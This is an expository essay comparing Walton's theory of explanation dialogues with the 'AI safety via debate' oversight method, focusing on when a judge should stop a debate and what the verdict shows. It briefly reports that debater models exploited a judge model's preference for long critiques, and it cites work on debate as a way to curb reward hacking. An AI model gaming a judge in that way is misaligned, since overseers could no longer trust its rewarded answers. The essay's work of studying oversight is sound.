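# When is the judge satisfied? Walton's explanation dialogue and the end of an AI debate

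## Dialogue types, AI debate and the question of when to stop

Douglas Walton (1942–2020) was a Canadian philosopher of argumentation, the study of how people offer and test reasons in conversation. He treated explanation as a kind of dialogue that succeeds when the person who asked for the explanation comes to understand what the explainer already understands. AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence that three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for answers to a question, and a judge less capable than either of them picks the winner. In both cases, someone who knows less listens to someone who knows more, and the exchange has to end at some point. Walton set out conditions for a successful explanation, but it is not obvious that they describe a debate judge who feels ready to rule, partly because the two theories were developed separately and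 partly because "the dialogue is over" can mean several things.

### Dialogue as a game

Logicians and computer scientists often model a conversation as a game in which players take turns. The rules fix which moves each player may make, what a move commits its speaker to, and when the exchange is over. Medieval logicians already worked on such systems, and Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, traces the modern study to two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971. Like the rules of chess, the rules of a dialogue game cover only what a player may do, not how to play well.

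Hamblin gave each player a commitment store, a public record of the statements the player has asserted or conceded. By his definition, which Bex and Walton (2011) repeat in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, a speaker becomes committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing when someone else makes it, or by accepting other statements from which it clearly follows. Prakken's running example, an argument between Paul and Olga about Paul's car, shows how the stores work. Its first four moves are as follows.

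| Move | Paul's store afterwards | Olga's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paul claims that his car is safe | the car is safe | empty |
| Olga asks why | the car is safe | empty |
| Paul gives as his reason that it has an airbag | the car is safe; it has an airbag | empty |
| Olga concedes the airbag | the car is safe; it has an airbag | it has an airbag |

Asking why commits Olga to nothing, and she can concede that the car has an airbag without conceding that it is safe. She then denies that it is safe, citing newspaper reports of airbags that expand without cause. When Paul dismisses newspapers as a source on technical matters, she argues instead from the car's high top speed. Paul then gives up his claim, and "the car is safe" leaves his commitment store.

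A participant's commitment store need not match their beliefs. Prakken gives the example of an accused person who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty, which no rule of the game forbids. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, likewise rejects the idea that commitment is a state of mind and treats it as something to infer from what a person says and does in the exchange. The rules of a dialogue game can operate only on the record, which may not show whether a listener has understood.

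### Six types, and one that is missing

Conversations have different purposes, so a move that suits one may be out of place in another. Walton gives the example of a threat, which can be a legitimate tactic in a negotiation but a fallacy in a critical discussion. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by what the participants know beforehand, what each wants, and what the dialogue as a whole is for. Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney summarise these types in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*.

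| Type | Starting situation | Aim of the dialogue | What each participant is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other side |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, with a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best of it |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | More knowledge, and agreement | Find a proof or destroy one |
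| Information-seeking | One party does not know | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Deliberation | Something must be done | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Eristic (the quarrel) | Conflict and antagonism | An accommodation in the relationship | Hit the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

Walton and Krabbe's list does not include explanation, but they did not claim that the list was complete, as McBurney and Parsons note in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*. Walton developed explanation separately, in *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (2004) and *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (2011). Computer scientists who built on his work presented explanation as an addition to the list. In *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, Arioua and Croitoru (2015) say their work promotes a new type of dialogue.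 In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) coded 398 real explanation dialogues and then formalised explanation as a new basic type.

Hamblin noticed that "why?" can ask for either a reason to believe a statement or an account of why it is so. But Bex and Walton point out that in his formal system, a why-question can only request an argument. Walton tells the two requests apart by asking whether the statement is in doubt. Nobody doubts that cows can digest grass, so if someone asks why they can, the reply that they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes explains the fact rather than arguing for it. In Walton's theory, both parties accept the statement to be explained, called the explanandum, before the explanation begins.

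Bex and Walton turn this into rules. A player may request an explanation only of a statement to which both players are committed, and may argue only for a statement to which the other player is not committed. So an explanation cannot end with the explainee, the party who asked, accepting a disputed claim, because both players were already committed to the statement being explained. The dialogue succeeds if the explainer gives the explainee the understanding they lacked. Information-seeking is the closest of the original six dialogue types, but it fits badly, because it assumes that the person asking does not know the answer to a question, and a person who wants an explanation may already know that something is so and still be puzzled by it.

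Debate has no row of its own in the table either. Greenwood and colleagues regard debate as a mixture that may contain persuasion, information-seeking and antagonism.

### A debate between two AI systems

Debate in AI safety is much more regimented than parliamentary debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduce the method in *AI safety via debate* with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One AI system, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The judge may, for example, be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.

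The judge's verdict serves as a training signal for the debaters. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to maximise its own chance of winning. Once trained, the systems need not debate at all, because a user can ask a question and take the opening answer. The judge's decision therefore both settles the question about a holiday and rewards a way of arguing. If judges regularly reward the wrong side, the systems learn from that.

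Later experiments keep this outline. In the single-judge version of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defend opposing statements for three rounds, with the stated goal of persuading the judge. The instructions forbid them to concede or abandon their statements, so the exchange will not end in agreement between them, as Paul's argument with Olga could if he admitted that he was wrong.

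Debate uses a judge who is weaker than the debaters because it is meant for tasks where even a finished answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Irving and colleagues distinguish these from tasks that a person can demonstrate and tasks that a person cannot perform but can assess, such as a robot's backflip. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a post on the research plans of a UK government institute, describes the problem as how to reward the right behaviour in superhuman systems when people often cannot efficiently judge what those systems do.

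The hope is that an opponent will find the flaws a judge would miss. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice shown a single move by a superhuman program cannot tell whether it is good, but can let a second copy of the program reply, watch the game to its end and count the score. Questions in ordinary language have no score to count, so the method rests instead on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call that claim empirical, to be settled case by case. To test it now, researchers need a judge at a disadvantage, and one way to create one is to withhold material. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which the judge had to answer questions about a story without being able to read it.

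The same line of work supplied consultancy, the set-up usually compared with debate. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions the system. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) treats a set-up without an adversary as closer to consultancy than to debate. Consultancy also looks more like Walton's explanation dialogue than debate does, since it has two parties and one questions the other. The likeness is only partial, because the consultant's answer is in doubt.

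### Three things in one ending

To ask when a dialogue ends is to ask up to three questions at once, and dialogue theory has the means to separate them.

A termination rule determines when no further move is allowed. In Prakken's notation, a protocol P assigns each legal dialogue d a set P(d) of allowed next moves, and d has terminated when P(d) = ∅. A separate outcome rule names the winners and losers of a persuasion dialogue with respect to a topic t. Prakken requires that a winner has not changed sides, so a proponent of t can win only if t is in that player's commitment store at the end, and an opponent can win only if t is not in theirs. A success condition states what must hold for the dialogue to have reached its aim.

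The tests for termination, winning and success can give different results for the same conversation. Suppose that the protocol allows no move after Paul's retraction, so his argument with Olga has terminated. Olga has won if the outcome rule makes a player lose by withdrawing the original claim. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), which tests language models in dialogues of Prakken's kind, instead awards a win when the opponent concedes the player's original claim. Olga has not won under that rule, because on the formal record Paul has withdrawn his own claim without conceding hers. Walton and Krabbe count a conflict as resolved only when all parties share the same point of view. Olga's store contains the statement that the car is not safe, while Paul's contains nothing on the matter. Paul may well have been talked out of one view without being talked into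 another, in which case the dialogue has ended, quite possibly with a winner, but the conflict has not been fully resolved.

An explanation dialogue can end without succeeding. In Arioua and Croitoru's system, the dialogue terminates when the explainee declares that he understands the topic or when the explainer declares herself unable to explain it, and only the first ending could be a success. No one wins, so explanation has no use for the sort of outcome rule that persuasion needs. Arioua and Croitoru count a dialogue as successful when the explainee has nothing left on the list of things not yet understood, but they grant that this does not establish that understanding really took place.

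The basic AI debate ends when the debaters reach the limit on statements, and the judge then chooses a winner. The debate succeeds only if that choice is right. It can run all three rounds and produce a clear winner, yet fail because the winner argued for something false.

### Satisfied and informed

A judge can be satisfied without being informed. Judges are satisfied, rightly or wrongly, when they are ready to rule and ask for nothing more. To be informed, they must understand the reasons that bear on the answer and be able to use them on further questions.

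The vacation debate shows how easily a judge can be satisfied without the information she needs. After the two opening answers, she may think Bali is obviously right because she has forgotten about the passport. One statement later, she may be just as sure of Alaska because she has never heard of the expedited service. Irving and colleagues therefore write of their own procedure, "We do not stop when the human thinks they can correctly judge". Walton has a similar worry about explainees. He writes in 2004 that a person's confidence of having understood something can be highly misleading, and for that reason he does not define understanding as the feeling of having understood.

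A judge can also understand the arguments without being satisfied, though this case is less familiar. Suppose that she has understood both the objection and the reply. She sees that the answer depends on whether a passport can arrive before the departure date, and she could work out unaided that Bali would be impossible again if the trip were brought forward to next week. She may still want another round, because Alice has found one hidden snag and there may be others. If the limit on statements has been reached, she will have to rule anyway, still uneasy about the arguments she has not heard.

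Do Walton's conditions for a successful explanation describe a satisfied judge, or only an informed one? If they describe only an informed one, should a debate continue until the judge is informed?

No publication appears to compare Walton's explanation dialogue with AI debate directly, so the three views below are reconstructed from work written for other purposes. In related work, McBurney and Parsons propose dialogues in which a person or a machine questions an explanation of an AI system's decision, though they are unsure whether to class these as persuasion or information-seeking. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a judge model to question another model's moral reasoning with Walton's critical questions, which are stock questions that test the weak points of a familiar pattern of argument. Neither project addresses when a judge between two debaters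 has heard enough.

One view is that the judge is an explainee, so the debaters must make her understand, and the debate succeeds only when she does. A rival view is that debate is persuasion before a third party, which is close to how Walton described debates in 1993, so conditions made for explanation belong to a different kind of dialogue. A third view is that a judge need not understand the matter to rule well, as long as the procedure gives a false claim only a small chance of being accepted. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites encouraging results from complexity theory in which a verifier with little computing power correctly judges the output of a far more powerful prover.

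## How Walton's explanation dialogue ends

In 2004, Walton stated conditions for a successful explanation. Depending on what they require, they may describe a satisfied judge, an informed one or neither. Walton, and computer scientists who built on his work, later added rules for ending the dialogue, and not all of these rules are consistent with the original conditions.

### Eleven conditions

Walton uses the example of an office photocopier. Arlene has used the machine many times. Bob knows how photocopiers generally work but has never used this one, and he asks her how to make two-sided copies from one-sided originals. The table applies Walton's eleven conditions to their conversation.

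| Group | Condition | What it requires | Arlene and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Precondition | The dialogue has collaborative rules and a collective goal | Both want Bob to be able to use the machine |
| Dialogue | Question | The explainee asks a why-question or how-question that contains a key presumption | Bob asks how to make the copies |
| Dialogue | Presumption | Both parties already accept the presumption | Both accept that the machine can make them |
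| Understanding | Explainer's understanding | The explainer has special knowledge, understanding or information about the presumption | Arlene knows the machine |
| Understanding | Explainee's lack | The explainee does not have it | Bob does not know the machine |
| Understanding | Empathy | The explainer understands how the explainee sees the matter and what he takes for granted | Arlene can tell which features will puzzle someone used to other machines |
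| Understanding | Clear language | An explainer who is an expert uses language the explainee can follow | Hardly applies, since neither is an expert |
| Success | Inference | The explainer supplies a chain of reasoning that ends in the presumption | Arlene goes through the steps that produce two-sided copies |
| Success | Premise understanding | The explainee understands every premise in the chain | Bob knows what each setting does |
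| Success | Inference understanding | The explainee understands every inference in the chain | Bob sees why each step leads to the next |
| Success | Transfer | Through that reasoning, the explainee comes to understand what he previously did not | Bob now understands how to make the copies |

An explanation succeeds only if it meets all the conditions. If it meets only some of them, Walton still counts it as an explanation attempt. He expects most judgments of success to depend on the transfer condition, but he leaves for case studies the question of how well an explanation must transfer understanding to succeed.

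The conditions define success but don't specify when to stop talking. Arlene may meet them all and keep talking, or a phone call may interrupt them when Bob has understood only half of the steps.

The understanding Arlene has to transfer depends on Bob's question. Walton takes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who asks this may want to know why Adam, rather than somebody else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other food, or why he ate it rather than doing something else with it. A good answer about Adam may be useless to someone who was wondering about the apple. The transfer condition therefore refers back to the lack of understanding that the question indicated.

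The explainer may have to guess what the listener is missing. Walton cites EDGE, a program by the computer scientist Alison Cawsey. Users who were lost but could not say why could press a "what?" button, and the program would guess the cause and try to fix it. Walton accepts that an explanation may fail if the two people share too little background. He also lets the standard for success vary with the audience. A jury needs a different level of understanding of an expert witness's finding than a colleague does, so an explanation that works in court may fail in the laboratory.

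None of the eleven conditions plainly requires the explanation to be true. The closest is the condition on the explainer's understanding, but the explainer can meet it by having only "information", and Walton bases his theory on what the parties accept rather than on what they know. Suppose Arlene gives Bob a clear but mistaken account of why the machine jams, and he follows every step. It is arguable whether he has understood why the machine jams or only what Arlene thinks, and the conditions do not settle this.

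### Accepted or in doubt

The presumption condition matches Walton's test for telling an explanation from an argument, which is whether the statement at issue is in doubt. The chain of reasoning may be the same in both, because they differ in what the speaker uses it for.

He admits that the test does not decide every case. Words such as "thus" and "therefore" appear in both explanations and arguments, and a short passage may not show what its readers already accept. In such cases, he advises evaluating the passage conditionally, by one set of standards if it is an argument and by another if it is an explanation.

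Bex and Walton give an example in which the purpose of the dialogue changes partway through. Allen thinks the city council should ban tearing down the old warehouses in Evanston. Beth asks for a justification, and he replies that they are architecturally valuable. She asks why, and he replies that the older buildings give the town its distinctive character. Beth agrees but asks why they do, and Allen answers that the warehouses are architecturally valuable. As an argument this would be circular, since each statement would rest on the other. Bex and Walton regard it as harmless because Beth had already agreed that the buildings give the town its character, so Allen no longer had to prove it and was only helping her understand it. If she had still doubted it, he would have had to argue for it.

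Other philosophers are less sure that arguments and explanations can be sharply separated. Dufour (2017) calls it a vexed question whether they form exclusive classes. *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* defends a practical distinction much like Walton's, but does not treat it as exclusive. This is a fair objection to using the test to sort written passages, since different readers may doubt different things. It has less force against a formal dialogue, in which each party's commitments are on record. Under Bex and Walton's rules, which depend on that record, a player can never be entitled to argue for a statement and to explain it at the same time. Walton (2015), in *Practical Reasoning in Arguments and Explanations*, likewise built the distinction into the rules, with different preconditions and postconditions for requesting an argument and requesting an explanation.

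### Two places to stop

The University of Windsor's repository dates Bex and Walton's article to 2011, but the journal record gives 2016 for the same volume and pages. A paper with the same title and authors also appears in the *CMNA12 proceedings*, from a 2012 workshop on computational models of argument. The journal article therefore dates from 2016, though the system is several years older.

The system has ten moves. Five are standard in formal argument, namely to claim, argue, challenge, concede and retract. The other five belong to explanation. A player can request an explanation, give one, declare an inability to give one, respond positively to show that he understands, or respond negatively to show that he does not. Ten of the system's sixteen rules govern turn-taking, consistency and argument. The remaining six, in paraphrase, govern explanation:

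11. A player may request an explanation only of a statement to which both players are committed.
12. A player may request an explanation only if he has no explanation scheme for the statement in his own knowledge base.
13. The only replies to a request are an explanation and a declaration of inability.
14. A player may explain only a statement to which both players are committed.
15. A player may explain a statement only if he has an explanation scheme for it and the other player does not.
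16. A positive or negative response always follows an explanation.

An explanation scheme is a generic scenario of how things usually go. Most people have one for restaurants, so they can't make sense of a story in which a man orders a hamburger, then takes off his trousers and offers them to the waiter. The story makes sense once they learn that the waiter had spilled hot soup on the man's legs, because it then fits a different scheme.

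Rules 12 and 15 depend on which schemes a player has in his head. An onlooker with a full transcript can't check this, though he can check what each player is committed to. No rule adds the scheme to the explainee's knowledge base after a positive response. The system represents the gap in understanding before the explanation and the explainee's declaration after it, but not the transfer of understanding itself.

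Bex and Walton use a flow chart to show when the dialogue ends, which none of the sixteen rules specifies. The explainee asks a why-question, the explainer presents a story, the explainee finds an anomaly in it, and the explainer explains the anomaly. If the explainee accepts the explanation, the dialogue stops. If she is not satisfied, she probes deeper, and the two move into an examination dialogue, in which one party questions another to test what was said or understood. That dialogue stops once they have evaluated the explanation and the story has either held up or been refuted.

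At the first of these stopping points, the explainee accepts the explanation of an explanandum that was not in doubt. In Bex and Walton's example of the space shuttle Challenger, nobody doubts that the spacecraft exploded after lift-off. The explainee can accept or reject the story that it exploded because an O-ring, a seal in one of the booster rockets, had failed. If the examination refutes that story, the explosion still needs explaining, so the dialogue can end without a successful explanation.

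The flow chart's phrase "accepts the explanation" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the explainee understands the explanation, but in ordinary speech, a person who accepts an explanation usually also takes it to be right. In the list of moves, a positive response indicates understanding, and Bex and Walton stress that the issue is not whether the player is convinced. Their commitment rules bind a player to the explanations he puts forward and the claims he concedes, but do not mention explanations to which he has responded positively. An explainee could therefore say he understood the O-ring story without committing himself to the claim that the O-ring failed.

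### Testing the story and testing the listener

Bex and Walton use examination dialogue mainly to test the explanation. This kind of dialogue is more adversarial than explanation dialogue because the questioner may look for inconsistencies in the earlier replies, as a lawyer does with a witness. In the Challenger case, the full story runs from cold weather to brittle O-rings, then to flames leaking from the boosters and reaching the main fuel tank. The engineers' testimony supports the first two steps. An examiner could ask how the engineers knew that the O-rings were brittle, or whether anything else could have let the flames out.

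In 2007 Walton built a formal system of explanation called CE, and he published a further version in 2011. As Arioua and Croitoru describe it, a CE dialogue begins when the explainer asserts a statement that both parties believe and the explainee asks for an explanation. The explainer offers one or says she cannot, and the explainee then asks for more or acknowledges that he has understood. The 2011 version has an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage, and it shifts to an examination dialogue to test whether the explainee has understood. According to Madumal and colleagues, the examination forms the closing stage and has two rules, both governed by the explainee.

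The shift to examination changes what counts as the end of an explanation. The 2004 conditions depend on whether Bob understands the photocopier, but they don't require anyone to check that he does. In the 2011 version, when Bob says he understands, someone has to check.

Testing the explanation and testing the explainee can give different results. A student may understand the O-ring story well enough to work out what would probably have happened in warm weather, even if later evidence refutes the story. Another student may be able only to repeat a correct, well-supported account. Testing the story would find fault only in the first case, and testing the student only in the second, so someone who wants to know whether an explanation was both right and successful needs both tests.

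### An empty store

Arioua and Croitoru's 2015 extension of CE gives the most exact account of an ending. It has a commitment store for the explainer and a second store for statements the explainee has not yet understood. A statement enters the second store when the explainee requests an explanation of it and leaves when he declares that he understands it. The dialogue counts as successful only if this store is empty.

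Their example is an explanation of why coal is black. In the table, φ is the statement that coal is black, and Γ is the set of statements the explainer first offers to explain it. ρ is one of the statements in Γ, Γ′ is an explanation of ρ, and Γ″ is a second explanation of φ.

| Move | Speaker and content | Not yet understood | Explainer's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainer asserts φ | ∅ | φ |
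| 2 | Explainee asks for an explanation of φ | φ | φ |
| 3 | Explainer offers Γ | φ | φ, Γ |
| 4 | Explainee does not understand ρ | φ | φ, Γ |
| 5 | Explainee asks for an explanation of ρ | φ, ρ | φ, Γ |
| 6 | Explainer offers Γ′ | φ, ρ | φ, Γ, Γ′ |
| 7 | Explainee understands ρ | φ | φ, Γ, Γ′ |
| 8 | Explainee does not understand Γ as a whole | φ | φ, Γ, Γ′ |
| 9 | Explainer offers Γ″ | φ | φ, Γ, Γ′, Γ″ |
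| 10 | Explainee understands φ | ∅ | φ, Γ, Γ′, Γ″ |

Moves 7 and 8 show that an explainee can grasp a part and still miss the whole. The explainer has cleared up ρ, yet the explanation to which it belongs still makes no sense to him, and she has to try a different one. (Read strictly, the rules do not allow move 5. It replies to move 4, which the explainee also made, and rule R4 forbids players to reply to their own moves. The example evidently assumes an exception.)

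If the explainer had declared after move 2 that she had no explanation, the dialogue would have ended with φ still in the store.

An empty store is a weaker requirement than Walton's. At move 4 the explainee says that he does not understand ρ, but the store does not change, because only a request for an explanation adds anything to it. The rules allow him to skip the request and, still puzzled by ρ, declare that he understands why coal is black. The dialogue would then end after five moves with an empty store and count as a success. By Walton's premise understanding condition it would be a failure, because the explainee has said that he does not understand one of the premises.

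The system also deletes a statement from the store of things not yet understood when the explainer wins an argument about it. After she offers an explanation, the parties may shift to an argument about one of the statements in it. In the coal example, Γ includes the statement that the Earth is more than a million years old. The explainee asks why he should believe that, hears two arguments and concedes. Walton's test was meant to prevent such deletions, because removing doubt is the purpose of an argument, not of an explanation. Someone can be persuaded of the Earth's age without understanding what it has to do with coal.

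Under rule R6, an explainee who has replied that he understands an explanation may not later reply that he does not. Arioua and Croitoru justify the rule by assuming a prudent explainee, who declares understanding only when he is sure of it. They acknowledge that people can have the illusion of understanding and may deserve a second chance, but they leave that case aside for simplicity. Many people discover that they have not understood something only when they try to use it, and R6 gives an explainee no legal way to withdraw his declaration at that point.

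Arioua and Croitoru also prove that their dialogues terminate if each statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation contains finitely many statements. The first condition limits how many attempts can answer one request, and the second limits how many new requests can arise from one attempt. The explainer also has only finitely many explanations, so a chain of questions about explanations of explanations eventually ends. Since no player may make the same reply twice to the same move, the whole dialogue must end too.

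The dialogue can still take many moves. Let D(φ) be the length of the longest chain of statements in which the first helps explain φ and each later one helps explain the one before it. If every statement has k explanations of k statements each, Arioua and Croitoru put the worst case at O(k^D(φ)) moves. This looks too low, because a single request can lead to k attempts with k statements each, and so to k² new requests. The total would then grow roughly as k^(2D(φ)). Either way, the worst case is exponential in D(φ).

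Their worst case is an explainee who asks about everything, receives every available explanation and understands none of them. The theorem guarantees that even this dialogue will end, but not that the explainee will learn anything from it.

An empty store does not prove that the explainee has understood, so Arioua and Croitoru suggest Walton's examination dialogue as another way to judge success. Their slides on the same work list the shift to examination and the treatment of illusory understanding as features that CE has and their own system lacks, though their general method for shifting between dialogues could accommodate both.

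### How real explanations end

Madumal and colleagues instead derived their rules from transcripts. Their 398 explanation dialogues came from six collections, including journalists' interviews, conversations with chatbots, question sessions on Reddit and transcripts from the Supreme Court. They labelled each passage by hand as a question, explanation, affirmation and so on, and looked at which type came last.

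In five of the six collections, all but the Reddit sessions, the dialogues most often ended with an explanation. The next most common ending was the explainer affirming the explainee's acknowledgement. Madumal and colleagues therefore allow an explanation dialogue to end either after an explanation or after someone affirms it, but Bex and Walton's system always requires a positive or negative response to the explanation.

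The difference comes partly from how Madumal and colleagues coded the dialogues. They treated a dialogue as finished when a question raised a new topic, so an explanation could come last because the explainee had moved on. A Supreme Court justice who turns to another matter may have understood the lawyer's answer or given up on it. The explainee may also have affirmed an earlier explanation in the same dialogue. People in the transcripts often left an explanation without a final "I understand", but they may still have understood it.

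Madumal and colleagues found no separate examination stage in their data. The nearest thing was the explainee affirming that they had understood, which the researchers treat as their model's counterpart to Walton's examination. That describes ordinary conversation well enough, since few people quiz a colleague after explaining something. But Walton wanted the examination to test the explainee's claim to have understood, and this model counts the claim itself as the examination.

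They then tested their model with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game about building railway routes. A software assistant predicted the opponent's plans and explained its predictions in a chat window, though a hidden human operator wrote the messages. Of 101 dialogues, 96 followed the model, which is less impressive given that the operator had been told to follow its rules. One of the dialogues also shows how little an ending may reveal about the explainee. The assistant had predicted that the opponent would build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player disagreed and named El Paso, the assistant agreed, and the dialogue ended there, so only the explainer had changed their mind.

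The poster *How to End an Explanation* presents a study of 22 conversations in which one person explained the board game *Quarto!* to another. The researchers did not interrupt or stop the explanations, so the participants had to end them. They hypothesized that the closing is especially important in explanations because participants use it to make sure of understanding. This is closer to Walton's closing stage than to Madumal and colleagues' rule, but making sure may still consist only of asking "All clear?" and hearing "Yes".

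### Understanding on the record

Critics of Walton's approach, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, held that understanding is psychological and varies from person to person, so it cannot be the basis for a theory of explanation. Walton replied that understanding in a dialogue is best seen "as an extension of commitment". He relied on what people say because commitments, unlike beliefs, are on the record. He wrote that understanding likewise represents the stance a participant has taken in the dialogue, along with what the others may assume he does or should understand.

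This position is stronger than it may look because commitments have consequences. In Walton's example, a man who orders a hamburger in a diner commits himself to paying for it, even though he hasn't mentioned money. A speaker who gives up a statement that follows from another of his commitments has to deal with the inconsistency. Similarly, if Bob says he understands how to make two-sided copies but cannot say which way to load the paper, Arlene can point out the inconsistency.

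She can do so only if the subject comes up. If Bob says "I understand" and leaves, the record contains his stance and nothing that conflicts with it.

The transfer condition can then be read in two ways. If understanding is only a stance, Bob's declaration nearly satisfies the condition, whether or not he can work the machine. Adding what he *should* understand does not help, since a person may not understand what everyone around him is entitled to assume he understands. If transfer requires more than a stance, the commitment store is not enough to establish that it has happened. Walton's warning about misleading confidence and his later use of examination dialogue suggest that he wanted something more, but he never specifies what in the 2004 paper.

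In their slides, Arioua and Croitoru mention two definitions of understanding as possible future work. Under the first, a person understands a statement if she has causal knowledge about it. Under the second, she understands it if she can tell what would happen if it were not true. Both definitions depend on what she knows or can work out, not on what she has declared.

Suppose Arlene gives the same instructions to Bob and to a second newcomer, and both reply "I understand", but only Bob can now make the copies. The two transcripts are identical, and both stores of things not yet understood are empty. To find the difference, Arlene would have to ask each of them something she had not told them, such as what to do when the originals are two-sided as well.

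## How AI debates end and what the verdict records

The judge in an AI debate gives a verdict, and the debate can end without her saying "I understand". Depending on the protocol, it may end when it reaches a set limit, the judge stops it, a debater resigns, the dispute narrows to something the judge can check, or a program detects that opinions have stopped changing. The ending determines which arguments she has heard, and so how much other people can learn from her verdict.

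### A limit set in advance

The simplest rule ends the debate after a fixed number of turns. In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all. The judge was an image classifier that saw only those pixels, and the label it scored higher won. It could not request more pixels, so whether it was satisfied played no part in ending the debate.

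Debates in language can work the same way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one language model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model judges after Bob's critique or, in a longer version, after Alice's reply to it. The judge reads the question and the players' visible text but not their private reasoning, and it decides only whether Alice's final answer is correct, however she reached it.

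The researchers run the judge eight times on each exchange and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The 0.75 is how often the judge model chose Alice, which is different from a judge being 75% sure.

Debates with a limit on turns may also need a limit on length. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques and rebuttals at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any that went over. They concede that a short critique may leave out an explanation that would have helped the judge.

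*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats debate as a way of labelling answers for reward. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this use with deployment, where the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. She will act on that answer, so it matters whether she could defend it or apply it elsewhere. For training, Irving and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to predict human verdicts could judge most debates, so those debates would not need to satisfy a person.

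### The judge calls a halt

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the decision belongs to a judge who, unlike the debaters, has not read the story. She first states how probable she finds each of the two answers, and the debaters then submit their opening statements at the same time. After that, each debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story.

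On her turns, the judge can ask questions, explain how she reads the debate or tell a debater what to prove. She also updates her probabilities, which the debaters can see, and chooses whether to continue. If she ends the debate, her current probabilities become the verdict.

Her score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Certainty in the correct answer earns 0 before the deduction, and an even split earns −1. The formula rewards her for reporting her real beliefs. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability she gives to that debater's answer, with no deduction for length, because a deduction would encourage a debater who expected to lose to lose faster. The scores fed a leaderboard, while the judges' pay was hourly.

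The deduction gives "enough" a fairly exact meaning. A judge who wants the best average score should stop when she expects another round to improve the logarithmic term by less than the 0.05 deduction. If she is 92% confident and well calibrated, stopping gives her an expected score of about −0.40 before deductions, so a round that settled the matter would gain her about eight times the deduction. Above about 99.4%, even a conclusive answer would gain her less than the deduction. But she may reasonably stop at 70% if she thinks the debaters have nothing useful left to say.

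This makes stopping a forecast about arguments she has not heard, and an objection like the one about the passport is hard to forecast.

The judges in the experiment sometimes stopped too soon. Among the debates that produced wrong verdicts, the researchers found that the judge had ended 25% after a single round. In 8%, she had stopped immediately after changing her preferred answer, so the debaters could not reply to her new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations, or increasing the reward for being correct.

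The judge's written comments might show whether she has followed the arguments, but the score depends only on her final probability and the number of rounds. The verdict alone shows how sure she was, but not her reasons.

Other designs combine a judge with a maximum length. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one in which a judge makes the final decision after up to five rounds. According to the review, judges provide a clear termination rule, but relying on a single judge exposes the decision to that judge's biases, such as preferring an answer because of where it appears.

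### Narrowing the dispute

In Irving and colleagues' vacation debate, the exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. A debater who abandons an answer also loses. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because his answer, Bali, was enough to defeat Alaska.

Some disputes can end in a direct check instead. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and how many are in each half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. They repeat the process on that half until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

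Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could go as follows, though the judge would not see the column of true counts.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | None; the judge checks |

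At each step, the judge checks that the counts for the two halves add up. At the end, she divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob. She now knows that Alice's total was wrong, but not how many primes there are in the range. For a range up to a billion, about 30 halvings would be enough, and she would still test only one number.

The judge's confidence during this debate doesn't affect when it ends. She may have believed Alice until the last step. Her verdict records the result of a small check and an inference from the rules of the game to the larger claim.

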